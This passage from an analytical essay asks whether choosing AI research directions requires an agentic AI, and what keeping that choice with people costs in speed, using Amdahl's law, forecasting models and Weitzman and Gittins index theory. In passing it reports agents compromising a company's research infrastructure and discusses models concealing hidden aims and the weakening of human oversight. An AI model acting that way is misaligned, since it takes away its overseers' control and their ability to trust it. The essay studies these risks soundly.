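Bounded services can also get much of the benefit. Suppose a fresh service receives all the earlier results, picks ten contract lengths to test, and stops. Ten evenly spaced tests divide the range into eleven parts, so three rounds narrow it by a factor of 11³ = 1,331, which is enough to find the page. This takes 30 tests, compared with 10 for the fully adaptive method and about 1,000 for the fixed one. It also needs only three decisions, and a person can review the results between them. In real research, however, a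 result may show that length was the wrong thing to measure, and then testing more lengths won't help.

Drexler has a different reply, which is that AI developers can separate learning from acting. Each self-driving car, for example, runs fixed software while its maker collects the whole fleet's experience and trains the next version centrally. A fleet of *N* cars gathers experience *N* times as fast as one car, so a car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't compete. But cars get their data by driving, while much of research is deciding which data to produce. Drexler would give that decision to another service, which again raises the questions of how long that service works and who sets its goal.

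The learning advantage is also weakest for choosing research directions, because results come slowly. When a project takes a year, a person has plenty of time to read the same results, so an AI system has little advantage. This would change if AI shortened such projects to a week.

The commercial part of the argument doesn't depend on how fast anyone learns. Ngo observes that once a CEO can't improve on either an AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep them. He expects the two systems to merge into one that decides and acts, possibly with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

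Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, as a precedent. People used to win games by choosing well among the program's suggestions, but from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess players learn the result within hours, but research managers get no comparable feedback on their choice of projects, so they might hand over the choice too early or keep it long after they have stopped adding anything.

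The commercial pressure to build agents has turned out to be real. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that laboratories are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, and agents now run experiments at the leading companies. This supports Gwern's prediction about what companies build. It isn't evidence that choosing research directions well requires an agent, because a company may prefer an agent simply to save its managers the work of choosing.

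### General ability and persistent goals

AI research requires programming, mathematics, knowledge of hardware and some understanding of what people want from the results. A system that can handle all of this has most of the abilities that other intellectual work requires, and it could build further systems to supply the rest. So a service that can direct AI research well could do almost any intellectual task.

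Ngo supports this by noting that people use largely the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, combining the services in one system is probably more efficient, and better still if that system can learn new tasks without retraining. Bostrom makes a similar point about an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, people who can build a good oracle can probably also build a generally capable AI.

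Drexler accepts part of this argument. He intended "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services to mean much the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. In 2019 he denied only that any single service needed the whole range of abilities. That position is much harder to defend now that one foundation model can fill every role. Ngo's expectations about ability have held up better than Drexler's.

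But to conclude that the service is an agent, one also has to assume that general ability brings lasting goals with it. Ngo had two main reasons to expect this in 2019. Humans, the only known general intelligence, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals, and many researchers believed that they would reach superhuman general AI by training agents in simulated worlds. Early language models weakened both reasons, because they were quite general but poor at pursuing any goal for more than a few steps. Drexler had argued that human-like skills needn't come with human-like goals, and he was right about those early models.

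Gwern had thought the possibility that a tool might develop agent-like planning was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. A model that can predict what an ambitious research director would do next needs only the instruction, a memory and access to the machines to do it.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone able to build a safe general AI, whether or not from tools, could probably build an unsafe agent by the same methods. According to the post, this isn't a reason to avoid research on tools, because the danger exists with other approaches too. It also quotes Drexler's later remark that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

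Yudkowsky and Soares's website claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. A plausible mechanism is that training that rewards success on hard problems also rewards not giving up. If that is right, the risk comes more from the kind of training than from general ability. Companies particularly want persistence in AI systems that do research, because experiments often fail.

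Still, persisting at a task is different from having a goal that continues after the task ends. A model that has learned to work through 40 hours of failed experiments might stop when the time is up, or it might have learned to treat stopping as one more obstacle. Only the second would make a research service an agent in the sense that worries the critics. The o1 and CAPTCHA incidents don't show which is more likely, because both models were working on tasks that people had given them.

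## The case for leaving the choice with people, and its cost in speed

A company can use AI in research without first settling whether a good direction-setting service would be an agent. It can let AI systems run experiments and advise on what to do next, while people decide where staff and compute go. The survey, proposal, prediction and ranking services reconstructed from Drexler's report would still be useful, but a person would make the final decision to commit the budget. The company wouldn't automatically fund projects in ranked order, because that would in effect let the services choose.

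This position appeals to people on both sides of the earlier dispute. If the critics are right that choosing well requires an agent, the company avoids putting one in charge of how AI develops. If Drexler is right, the company loses little besides some speed. A manager who decides every quarter can also fund research on hidden aims even after the services have ranked it last four times in a row, without proving that the services were biased.

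Another argument for leaving the choice with people is efficiency. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* holds that research depends on taste and other intangibles that are hard to automate, and that the better way to speed it up for now is to combine the strengths of people and AI so that researchers get results back sooner. Unlike the argument from safety, this one would no longer hold if models acquired good taste.

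### Who sets the agenda in AI companies

The leading companies already work roughly this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people at the company still choose the research goals and which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. METR's finding about four leading companies, which Kanke cited, is consistent with this.

AI does much of the research work other than choosing directions. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company sorted its coding agents' output by type of activity, using an Epoch AI scheme that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. Because planning takes few words, this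 small fraction is weaker evidence than it looks that people still choose the directions. An agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code for its replacement.

OpenAI's researchers also steer work after handing it over. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

Anthropic describes the division of labour in terms of seniority. A new engineer might fix an export button, and a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude has become good at the first two kinds of task, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. In one recurring test, for which people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, Claude has to make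 a small training program run as fast as possible. Its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that the public should be able to see how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the headline number, which was that Claude leads about a quarter of the work. This doesn't by itself mean that Claude picks a quarter of the research directions, since a junior scientist can lead a project on a question that the head of the laboratory chose.

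It isn't clear how much companies keep the choice with people on principle, and how much because models are still bad at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes METR's finding that models are still worse at work that needs judgement than at coding. The article also gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and the article's example is choosing a new research direction.

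METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task close to choosing research directions, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The task is narrower than choosing a year's research, and the judges all worked for one organisation, but differences in preference can't easily explain why they found no useful designs at all.

If people choose the research directions mainly because the models' judgement is weak, this may last only until the models improve. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says the system should work under human supervision, which leaves open how much of the choosing the system would do.

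### Progress without machine taste

Anthropic considers the objection that its evidence of faster research misses the point, because people still do the work that matters most. It answers that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. On this view, research can keep accelerating even if Claude never acquires good taste. People would spend most of their time setting directions, which is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and each would steer far more research than before.

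Anthropic sketches three possible futures, which differ largely in how much people still choose:

- Progress stalls. Perhaps the judgement that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one can't come from more data and compute, or perhaps chips and energy run short. Anthropic includes this future for completeness but thinks it unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures has yet levelled off.
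- AI does most of the development while people go on setting directions and judging results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points here, and expects that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
- AI systems design their own successors. The supply of compute, or the rate at which the systems find ways to use it better, then sets the pace, and most people in the field move to oversight and verification.

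Anthropic notes that leaving the choice of research directions with people would limit the pace of research, because speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck to the parts that haven't sped up. The company has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect a similar limit across society, with the speed of human and organisational change limiting the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities do.

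### Working out the speed limit

The principle comes from computing, where engineers call it Amdahl's law. Suppose that people's choices take up a fraction *h* of the work and that AI makes the rest *s* times faster. The whole then becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. Take a project that lasts 100 days, five of which people spend choosing the direction. If the other 95 days of work go 20 times faster, they take 4.75 days, and the project takes 9.75 days instead of 100. That is about 10 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the five days of choosing would remain, so the project could never go more than 20 times faster.

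How much keeping people in charge slows research depends heavily on how fast the rest of the work has become. The last two columns below describe a rival that hands the choice to an AI system, so that choosing also becomes *s* times faster.

| Speedup of the other work | Whole project, people choose | Whole project, AI chooses | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 times | 2 times | 5% |
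| 5 times | 4.2 times | 5 times | 20% |
| 20 times | 10.3 times | 20 times | 95% |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 100 times | 495% |

The best public estimate of the actual pace is near the top of the table. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster improvement in models isn't quite the same as faster projects, but if the two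 rates are close, waiting for people to choose currently slows Anthropic by a few per cent.

That could change quickly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by two METR researchers, people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from either an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A few more gains of that size would move a company well down the table.

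All these figures rest on simplifying assumptions, including that direction-setting is 5% of the work. Anthropic says only that it is a single-digit percentage. If the other work were 20 times faster, a share of 1% would make the whole 16.8 times faster, and at most 100 times faster however fast the other work became. A share of 9% would make it 7.4 times faster, and at most 11. For the company Anthropic describes, in which 100 people do the work of 10,000, the human share could therefore be at most 1%. For them to do the work of 100,000, it could be at most 0.1%. To reduce their share that far, people would have to make much broader choices and leave AI to fill in far more of the detail.

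The formula also assumes that the choosing and the other work happen one after the other. If people choose the next direction while the current experiments run, a project can finish every five days, and the speedup rises from about 10 to 20. It can't pass 20 unless people choose faster or more of them choose at once. A team that chooses before the current experiments finish also can't use their results to make the choice.

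The time that people need may also change. A good ranking service might halve it from five days, which would raise the speedup from 10.3 to 13.8. But faster research could also give people more to read and turn down. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. If the five days became ten, the speedup would fall to 6.8.

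The largest omission is compute, because a training run takes just as long when an agent writes its code faster. Suppose that 30 of the 100 days are spent waiting for runs that nobody can shorten, and that AI makes the remaining 65 days of work 20 times faster. The project then takes 38.25 days if people choose and 33.5 if an AI system chooses, so the rival's advantage shrinks from 95% to 14%. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar allowance and guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the overall rate of progress. When compute is the bottleneck, the quality of the choice matters more than its speed, since avoiding a single useless 30-day run saves more time than the choosing takes.

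The formula doesn't account for quality. A rival that finishes 95% more projects gains nothing if its projects are worth half as much. If the other work is 20 times as fast, people make up for the delay when the directions they choose are worth, on average, 1.95 times as much as those an AI system would choose. Their directions need to be worth only 5% more if the other work is twice as fast, but almost six times as much if it is 100 times as fast. Nobody has measured this ratio for projects that take a year, because no one runs the rejected ones.

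### What forecasts make of automated taste

The calculation so far holds the quality of AI's choices fixed. Some forecasts let it improve, so that better AI makes better research decisions, which in turn produce better AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn express experimental taste as a *compute multiplier*. A researcher with a multiplier of two needs half as much experimental compute as a reference expert to reach the same score. Since December 2025, the best AI models' multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points they gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into two existing models of AI progress, and they call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

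The AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the previous one, any number of doublings would fit into four years. In practice something would run out first, but the progress before then would be enormous. With Kokotajlo's own settings, under which taste doubles about every 8 points, this singularity happens in 51% of simulations. If taste instead doubles every 4.6 points, it happens in 88%, and the median date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

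The change is based on a trend less than a year old. The 95% interval around the 4.6 points is 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's 8. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that their measurements on small, quickly scored tasks carry over to research at the largest companies, and that the parts of taste they didn't measure, including problem selection, improve just as fast.

A company that leaves problem selection with people deliberately breaks that last assumption. Its models may get better at designing experiments with every release, but the people choosing the problems don't get twice as good every few months. The 88% therefore applies only if companies have given up this arrangement or if problem selection matters little. Otherwise the figure would fall by an amount that depends on how much of the value of research comes from picking the right problem, which nobody knows.

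In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. In Jaffe and Sherburn's restatement, each additional point on the capabilities index must raise effective research effort by more than 0.154 in natural logarithms, or about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 0.09, so the feedback isn't yet strong enough, although they think it is getting stronger. They left research taste for later work.

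Jaffe and Sherburn add a term for experimental compute going further. A doubling every 4.6 points gives a gain of ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per point, which they scale by the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. With this term included, progress in a fully automated laboratory sustains itself if γ, the return to researcher quality, exceeds about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so most of their range is above that threshold.

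The result changes if many human researchers are still employed. When a third of research spending goes to them, only the upper half of the range for γ qualifies, and none of it does once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Human work doesn't improve with each new model, so spending on it weakens the feedback.

A company that needs people only to choose research directions could spend far less than a third of its budget on staff, because a dozen research directors cost little next to a large computing cluster. Judged by its spending, the company would look almost fully automated, and under the model, each advance could speed up the next. But it might still spend half its time waiting for the directors to decide. Leaving the choice with people therefore slows research mainly through this waiting, which a model based on shares of spending doesn't capture.

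### Competition

Companies may not keep an arrangement that slows them down. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They expect competition to push companies to automate research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. The table shows why this worry grows with time. A company can ignore a 5% disadvantage, but a rival that moves twice as fast will soon be well ahead.

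One answer is to apply the same limits to every developer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and has asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to build tools to manage the speed of development (80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead.

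A rule that people must choose research directions would be even harder to verify. An inspector can look for a training run, but a signature on a project plan looks the same whether the manager considered the plan for a week or just clicked "approve". Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads. If that share rose from 26% to 90% in a year, the evaluators would have reason to ask who was choosing the directions, but the share itself doesn't measure that.

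Companies do sometimes accept delay. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. So people can close off a research direction without leaving most of the chips idle. But OpenAI was responding to an incident and a specific warning, and it is harder to hold back every quarter when nothing has gone wrong.

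### Approval without understanding

People might also formally keep the choice but lose the ability to make it. In the 100-day example, a team that once chose three or four directions a year would choose about 37 and spend more than half its time choosing. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggled in 2025 to understand everything AI systems produced. They expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and leave less time to read them.

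Human reviewers can miss mistakes in code. Expert engineers wrote and let through the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website, and the company found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. Research proposals are harder to review, because nothing like a crash shows that a rejected proposal was better. A manager who always agrees with the top choice on the list may be using good judgement or just accepting the ranking.

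One remedy is for people to make fewer, broader choices. A manager can decide that a tenth of the compute should go to detecting hidden aims without following every experiment. People then still make the most important choices, but the AI system decides what counts as work on hidden aims, and it could use that compute on projects that will never find any. Managers would still have to examine a sample of the projects closely.

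A company could also test its managers by putting a few proposals with known flaws near the top of the list, such as a plan to solve a problem that someone solved last year, and counting how many get funded. If most do, the managers are no longer choosing in any useful sense, and their review slows research without protecting the company from bad proposals.

People's ability to choose research directions may be hard to preserve in the long run. If agents run all the projects, people who join the field now will have few failures of their own to learn from, and in ten years the company may have nobody whose judgement is worth waiting for. The company could have junior researchers run some projects themselves, but those projects would take longer.

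### If most progress needs little taste

Anthropic's account of how AI advances can also count against leaving the choice with people. If most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks, human judgement adds little. Leaving the choice with people would then slow a company down while hardly affecting the result.

TasteVal gives this some support, since neither the models nor the human experts submitted a solution with a component that was new to the literature. But people had already picked the problems, so it provides little evidence about how much it matters which problem a team works on for a year.

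Even routine repair work involves choosing what to fix. The team with the faulty language model could have worked on its handling of contracts, its agreeableness or its training costs, and competent, unoriginal work might have improved any of them. Taste, in the sense of brilliance, may matter little in such work, but the choice of what to fix still determines what kind of model the company ends up with.

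Unless someone deliberately chooses its direction, research will tend to go where progress is easiest to measure, because agents produce the most gains per day there. Training speed and performance on coding tests are easy to score, but there is no reliable measure of whether a model is concealing its aims. A model that conceals them well won't appear to need fixing.

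## When scoring projects one at a time is enough

A ranking service is easiest to restrict if it scores one proposal at a time and keeps no record of it. It then needs no access to the company's other plans or to the results from other copies. Whether a company loses anything by choosing research this way is partly a mathematical question, and economists and statisticians worked out much of the answer in the 1970s. Separate scores can give the best possible order of work, but only under strict conditions. The theorems are about boxes, slot machines and queues, so applying them to AI services is an inference.

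### Weitzman's rule

Suppose the team with the contract problem has time to try both of its approaches, one after the other. It will use only the better result, because the company needs one fix. Redesigning the model's internals (project A) has a small chance of a large payoff, and changing the training data (project B) has a better chance of a smaller one.

| | Cost *c* | Chance of success *p* | Payoff *V* | Stand-alone value *pV* − *c* | Index *V* − *c*/*p* |
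|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Project B | 9 | 0.9 | 55 | 40.5 | 45 |

The team should try A first, even though B on its own is worth four times as much. It pays 10 for a 20% chance of getting 100, in which case it stops. If A fails, it goes on to B, which is still worth 40.5. The expected total is −10 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40.5 = 42.4.

If the team starts with B, it pays 9 and has a 90% chance of getting 55. If B succeeds, the team should stop, because trying A as well would cost 10 for an expected improvement of 0.2 × (100 − 55) = 9. If B fails, the team tries A, which has an expected value of 10 after its cost. The expected total is −9 + 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 10 = 41.5.

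The index in the last column, which puts A first, comes from Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In the paper, Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely it is to contain prizes of various sizes. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she finds.

Weitzman gave each box a "reservation price" *z*, the sure prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between stopping with it and also opening the box. If she already has *z*, opening a box costs *c* and gains her *V* − *z* with probability *p*. She is indifferent when *p*(*V* − *z*) = *c*, so *z* = *V* − *c*/*p*. If the prize *x* can take many values and there is no discounting for delay, *z* solves E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)] = *c*. Weitzman proved that Pandora does best by always opening the closed box with the highest reservation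 price and stopping once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

Stand-alone value misleads here because the team can hold B in reserve. If A fails, the team has lost 10 but B is worth as much as ever. For two projects where any success ends the search, the advantage of starting with A works out as

*p*<sub>A</sub> *p*<sub>B</sub> (*z*<sub>A</sub> − *z*<sub>B</sub>)

or 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.9 in the example. The formula also shows that mistakes are cheap when two indices are close. If A's true chance of success were 18%, its index would be 44.4 and B should go first, but a team that still started with A would lose less than 0.1.

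Weitzman's example was a research department choosing between two production technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, less risky, and worth 55.5 on its own, against omega's 19.7. But omega has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, and the department expects more from starting with omega (56.3) than from starting with alpha (55.9). Weitzman concluded that unlikely projects with high payoffs should be "prime candidates for early investigation". A box's place in the order doesn't depend on how bad its bad outcomes are, as long as they stay below its reservation price, because Pandora can always go on to another box.

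The rule depends on the team being able to go on to another project after the first. If the team has time for only one, it should choose B, for 40.5 instead of 10. Weitzman points out that when Pandora may open only some of the boxes, she must first compare combinations to choose which set to consider, and then order that set by reservation price. A company that has to show results by the end of the quarter often faces this kind of limit.

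### The Gittins index

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals its full value at once, but research gives results in stages, and a team can leave a project and come back to it. John Gittins had already solved a more general problem that allows for this, which statisticians call the multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber gives the example of a researcher who must divide time among several favourite open problems.

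At each step the researcher works on one project, which yields a reward and moves at random to a new state. The other projects stay exactly as they were. A reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor β per step. The Gittins index of a project is

*G* = max over τ of E[Σ β<sup>*t*</sup>*r*<sub>*t*</sub>] / E[Σ β<sup>*t*</sup>]

where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, both sums run from step 0 to the step before τ, and τ is any rule for when to quit. In words, it is the best average reward per discounted step that the project offers to someone who can leave at a well-chosen moment. Gittins proved that always working on the project with the highest current index gives the largest expected total. The same comparison also determines when to leave a project.

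The index includes the value of what may be learned about a project by working on it. In one of Weber's examples, a doctor has seen one drug succeed in two of five trials and another in six of thirteen. If the doctor started with no opinion about either drug, he should estimate their chances of success at 43% and 47%. With β = 0.9, the drug with the lower estimated chance has the higher index, because less is known about it and it may turn out to be much better.

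Weber's proof shows what the theorem depends on. In the proof, a gambler pays a charge for each step of work on a project and is free to quit at any time. The charge starts as high as it can be while still making the project worth starting. If the project disappoints and the gambler is about to quit, the charge drops just enough to prevent it. The charges on each project therefore never rise. For example, one project might have charges of 10, 10, 9 and 5, and another 20, 15, 7 and 4.

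However the gambler plays, the expected rewards can't exceed the expected charges. Since early payments count for more, the gambler pays the most by always taking the project with the highest current charge, which here means paying 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5 and 4. Playing this way also breaks even, so it earns the largest possible reward. The argument works only if neither waiting nor work on other projects can change a project's sequence of charges.

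Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index* that Weitzman's rule and Gittins's theorem are cases of one general result. The result covers any set of independent processes that change only when someone selects them, and it assumes that the decision-maker knows all the probabilities. A prediction service would have to estimate those probabilities, but if its estimates were good and the other conditions held, a company could have a separate service score each project and lose nothing by it.

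### A test with no value of its own

People can often learn something about one research project from the result of another. Suppose the language model either loses the definition on page 2 or retains it but fails to apply it. Each fault needs a different fix, which costs 15 and is worth 40 if it works. Exactly one of the two fixes will work, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The team can run a test that costs 2 and shows which fix will work.

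Scored separately, each fix has an index of 40 − 15/0.5 = 10. The test produces nothing usable itself, so it scores −2 and ranks last, below doing nothing. If the team follows these scores, it tries one fix and, if that fails, the other, for an expected net gain of −15 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (40 − 15) = 17.5. If it runs the test first, it tries only the fix that works, for a net gain of −2 − 15 + 40 = 23. The test would be worth running at any cost below 7.5.

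A cleverer formula for scoring projects separately wouldn't help, because separate scores can't reflect how the projects are related. Suppose the test concerned a different part of the model and had no bearing on either fix. Each fix would still have the same cost, chance of success and payoff, and the test would still cost 2 and pay nothing. Any method that scores the three options separately would have to give them the same scores as before, even though the test would now be a waste of money.

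Weitzman thought it plausible that Pandora should favour boxes whose contents tell her about other boxes, but found it hard to turn this into a simple rule. When the boxes are correlated, she must balance finding a good prize quickly against learning quickly about the unopened boxes. In *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations*, Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2021) prove that her problem is essentially as hard to solve approximately as designing a decision tree, a branching plan of tests in which each result determines the next test. They add that it isn't clear whether the best plan even has a concise description.

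Scoring projects one at a time can still work under some kinds of dependence. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, solved a case in which the searcher learns about distinguishable types of opportunity during the search. *When and Where To Submit A Paper* (2024) derives an index for one form of correlation. These are special cases, and a company would need to know that its projects fit one of them.

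An index can also work well where nobody can prove it is best. Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money, is Pandora's problem with related boxes. Scully and Terenin report benchmark tests in which a Gittins index matched or beat most rival methods. They note that the index reflects what past trials revealed about the remaining options, but not what the next trial would reveal. That is enough when every trial is also a candidate solution, but not for the test of the language model, which is useful only for what it would reveal.

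Gittins's original theory was motivated partly by research planning. But according to *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995), research planning often has features that the theory leaves out, such as tasks that must precede others and tasks that influence one another. The paper proposes approximate indices for three models with these features and finds that the indices perform impressively. So scores can still be useful when tasks depend on each other, but someone has to design them around those dependencies.

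This matters for the neglected safety research discussed earlier. Much of the value of a method for detecting hidden aims comes from what the company would do differently after using it, such as stopping a release or changing how it trains the next model. A service that scores projects separately could leave out this value and rank the method last every quarter, even if the service were unbiased.

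### Projects that arrive, change or run side by side

New ideas turn up while a team is working. Scully and Terenin note that the Gittins rule is no longer the best one if these ideas can arrive in any pattern. It is still the best if they arrive at random at a constant average rate, like customers joining a queue, and the aim is to minimise the average wait. The same is true in "branching bandits", Gideon Weiss's model in which work on one project creates others with known probabilities. The original project's index then includes the value of its possible follow-ups.

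Asking for more ideas can have its own index. In *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019), a shopper decides which products to inspect and when to look for more. Ranking actions by an index is optimal there because each action reveals information only about the new options it creates. A company could similarly calculate an index for requesting 30 more proposals from its proposal service. But a new proposal often changes the value of old ones, for instance by offering a cheaper way to do the same thing, and then this result no longer applies. The company would also need to know how good future proposals are likely to be.

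A project's value, or the time it takes, can change while nobody works on it. A rival may publish the result, or a new model may cut three months of work to a week. Suppose one project is worth 10 whenever the team does it, and another is worth 8 this month but nothing afterwards, because a rival will have published by then. Each takes a month. The team gets 18 if it does the urgent project first, and 10 if it starts with the more valuable one.

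Peter Whittle introduced such "restless" bandits in 1988. He scored each project by how much a manager would have to be paid for leaving it idle to be equally willing to work on it or wait. Scully and Terenin describe this score, the Whittle index, as a good guide under certain conditions, but it isn't always the best one. If later payoffs count even slightly less than earlier ones, the two projects have Whittle indices of 10 and 8, so a team following the index would start with the wrong one.

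Ordinary bandits have fast exact solutions, but no efficient method is likely to solve restless bandits exactly. In *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved that restless bandits are PSPACE-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. This is true even when every project changes in a fully predictable way. The abstract of the later journal version, *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, describes the problem as PSPACE-complete, which means that a reasonable amount of memory is also enough to solve it.

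Large companies also run many projects at once. Weitzman left parallel search out of his model. *When and Where To Submit A Paper* credits Vishwanath, and Morgan and Manning, with extending such models to searchers who open several boxes at once. The difficulty arises even when the projects are independent. Suppose there are two copies each of projects A and B, and two teams that must start together and have time for one project each.

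- The index puts both copies of A at the top. The chance that at least one works is 36%, so the expected total is 36 − 20 = 16.
- Stand-alone value puts both copies of B at the top. At least one works 99% of the time, which gives 54.45 − 18 = 36.45.
- One copy of each gives 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 55 − 19 = 40.6.

Neither score identifies the best pair, because the value of the second project depends on which project the other team has taken. If several agents each take the top item on the same list, they will all choose the same project. Scully and Terenin cite results showing that, for discounted rewards and for queues, index rules remain close to optimal when several processes run in parallel. Those results don't apply when two teams have a single chance and only the better outcome counts.

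A team may also have more than one way to carry out a project. For example, it could test a new training method before adopting it, or adopt it untested. Scully and Terenin give the example of a box that costs 1 to open and is equally likely to contain 14 or nothing. If Pandora has no other prize, she should take the box unopened, for an expected 7, since opening it first would reduce that to 6. If she already has a prize of 10, she should open the box, because her expected payoff is then 11. So the right way to handle one project depends on what else is available. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. *Nested search* (2026), which finds an optimal index for its own search problem, leaves this kind of optional inspection to future work.

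### Payoffs that nobody can state

All these theorems take the payoffs as given, so they don't help a company that can't say how much a less agreeable model would be worth compared with a cheaper one.

A rough estimate of a project's payoff is sometimes enough. In the first example, A should go first as long as its payoff is above 95, so managers who are sure the payoff is between 150 and 300 don't need an exact number. If they think it is between 80 and 120, either order could be right. The company can then easily use Weitzman's formula to calculate how much a wrong order would cost, but only for payoffs it is willing to consider.

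Scoring projects one at a time works less well when people find out what they want by doing the research. Work on agreeableness might show that users hardly mind being contradicted, or that flattery does more harm than people thought. Either finding would change the value of every other project that makes the model more or less agreeable. The projects would then be linked by what people want, even if their chances of success were unrelated.

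Giving the choice to an agent wouldn't supply the missing payoffs. The agent's choices would imply some weighting of safety against cost, which managers would probably find harder to examine than a column of points they had assigned themselves.

### Ranking the whole portfolio

A ranking service could receive all the proposals at once, along with a description of how they are related, and return an order or a plan. With the two fixes and the test, it would only need to compare a handful of plans to find that testing first is worth 23. So the failure of separate scores doesn't show that choosing research directions requires an agent.

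But the company would have to change more than the last step. In the sequence of services reconstructed from Drexler's report, the ranking service already receives every forecast, but the prediction service makes each one separately. Two forecasts of 50% don't show that exactly one of the fixes will work. Someone has to forecast the projects together, which quickly becomes unmanageable if done in full. Thirty independent projects that either succeed or fail need 30 probabilities. If the projects can depend on each other in any way, the forecast needs a probability for each of the 2³⁰ combinations of outcomes, or about a billion. In practice, the service would have to judge which few connections matter.

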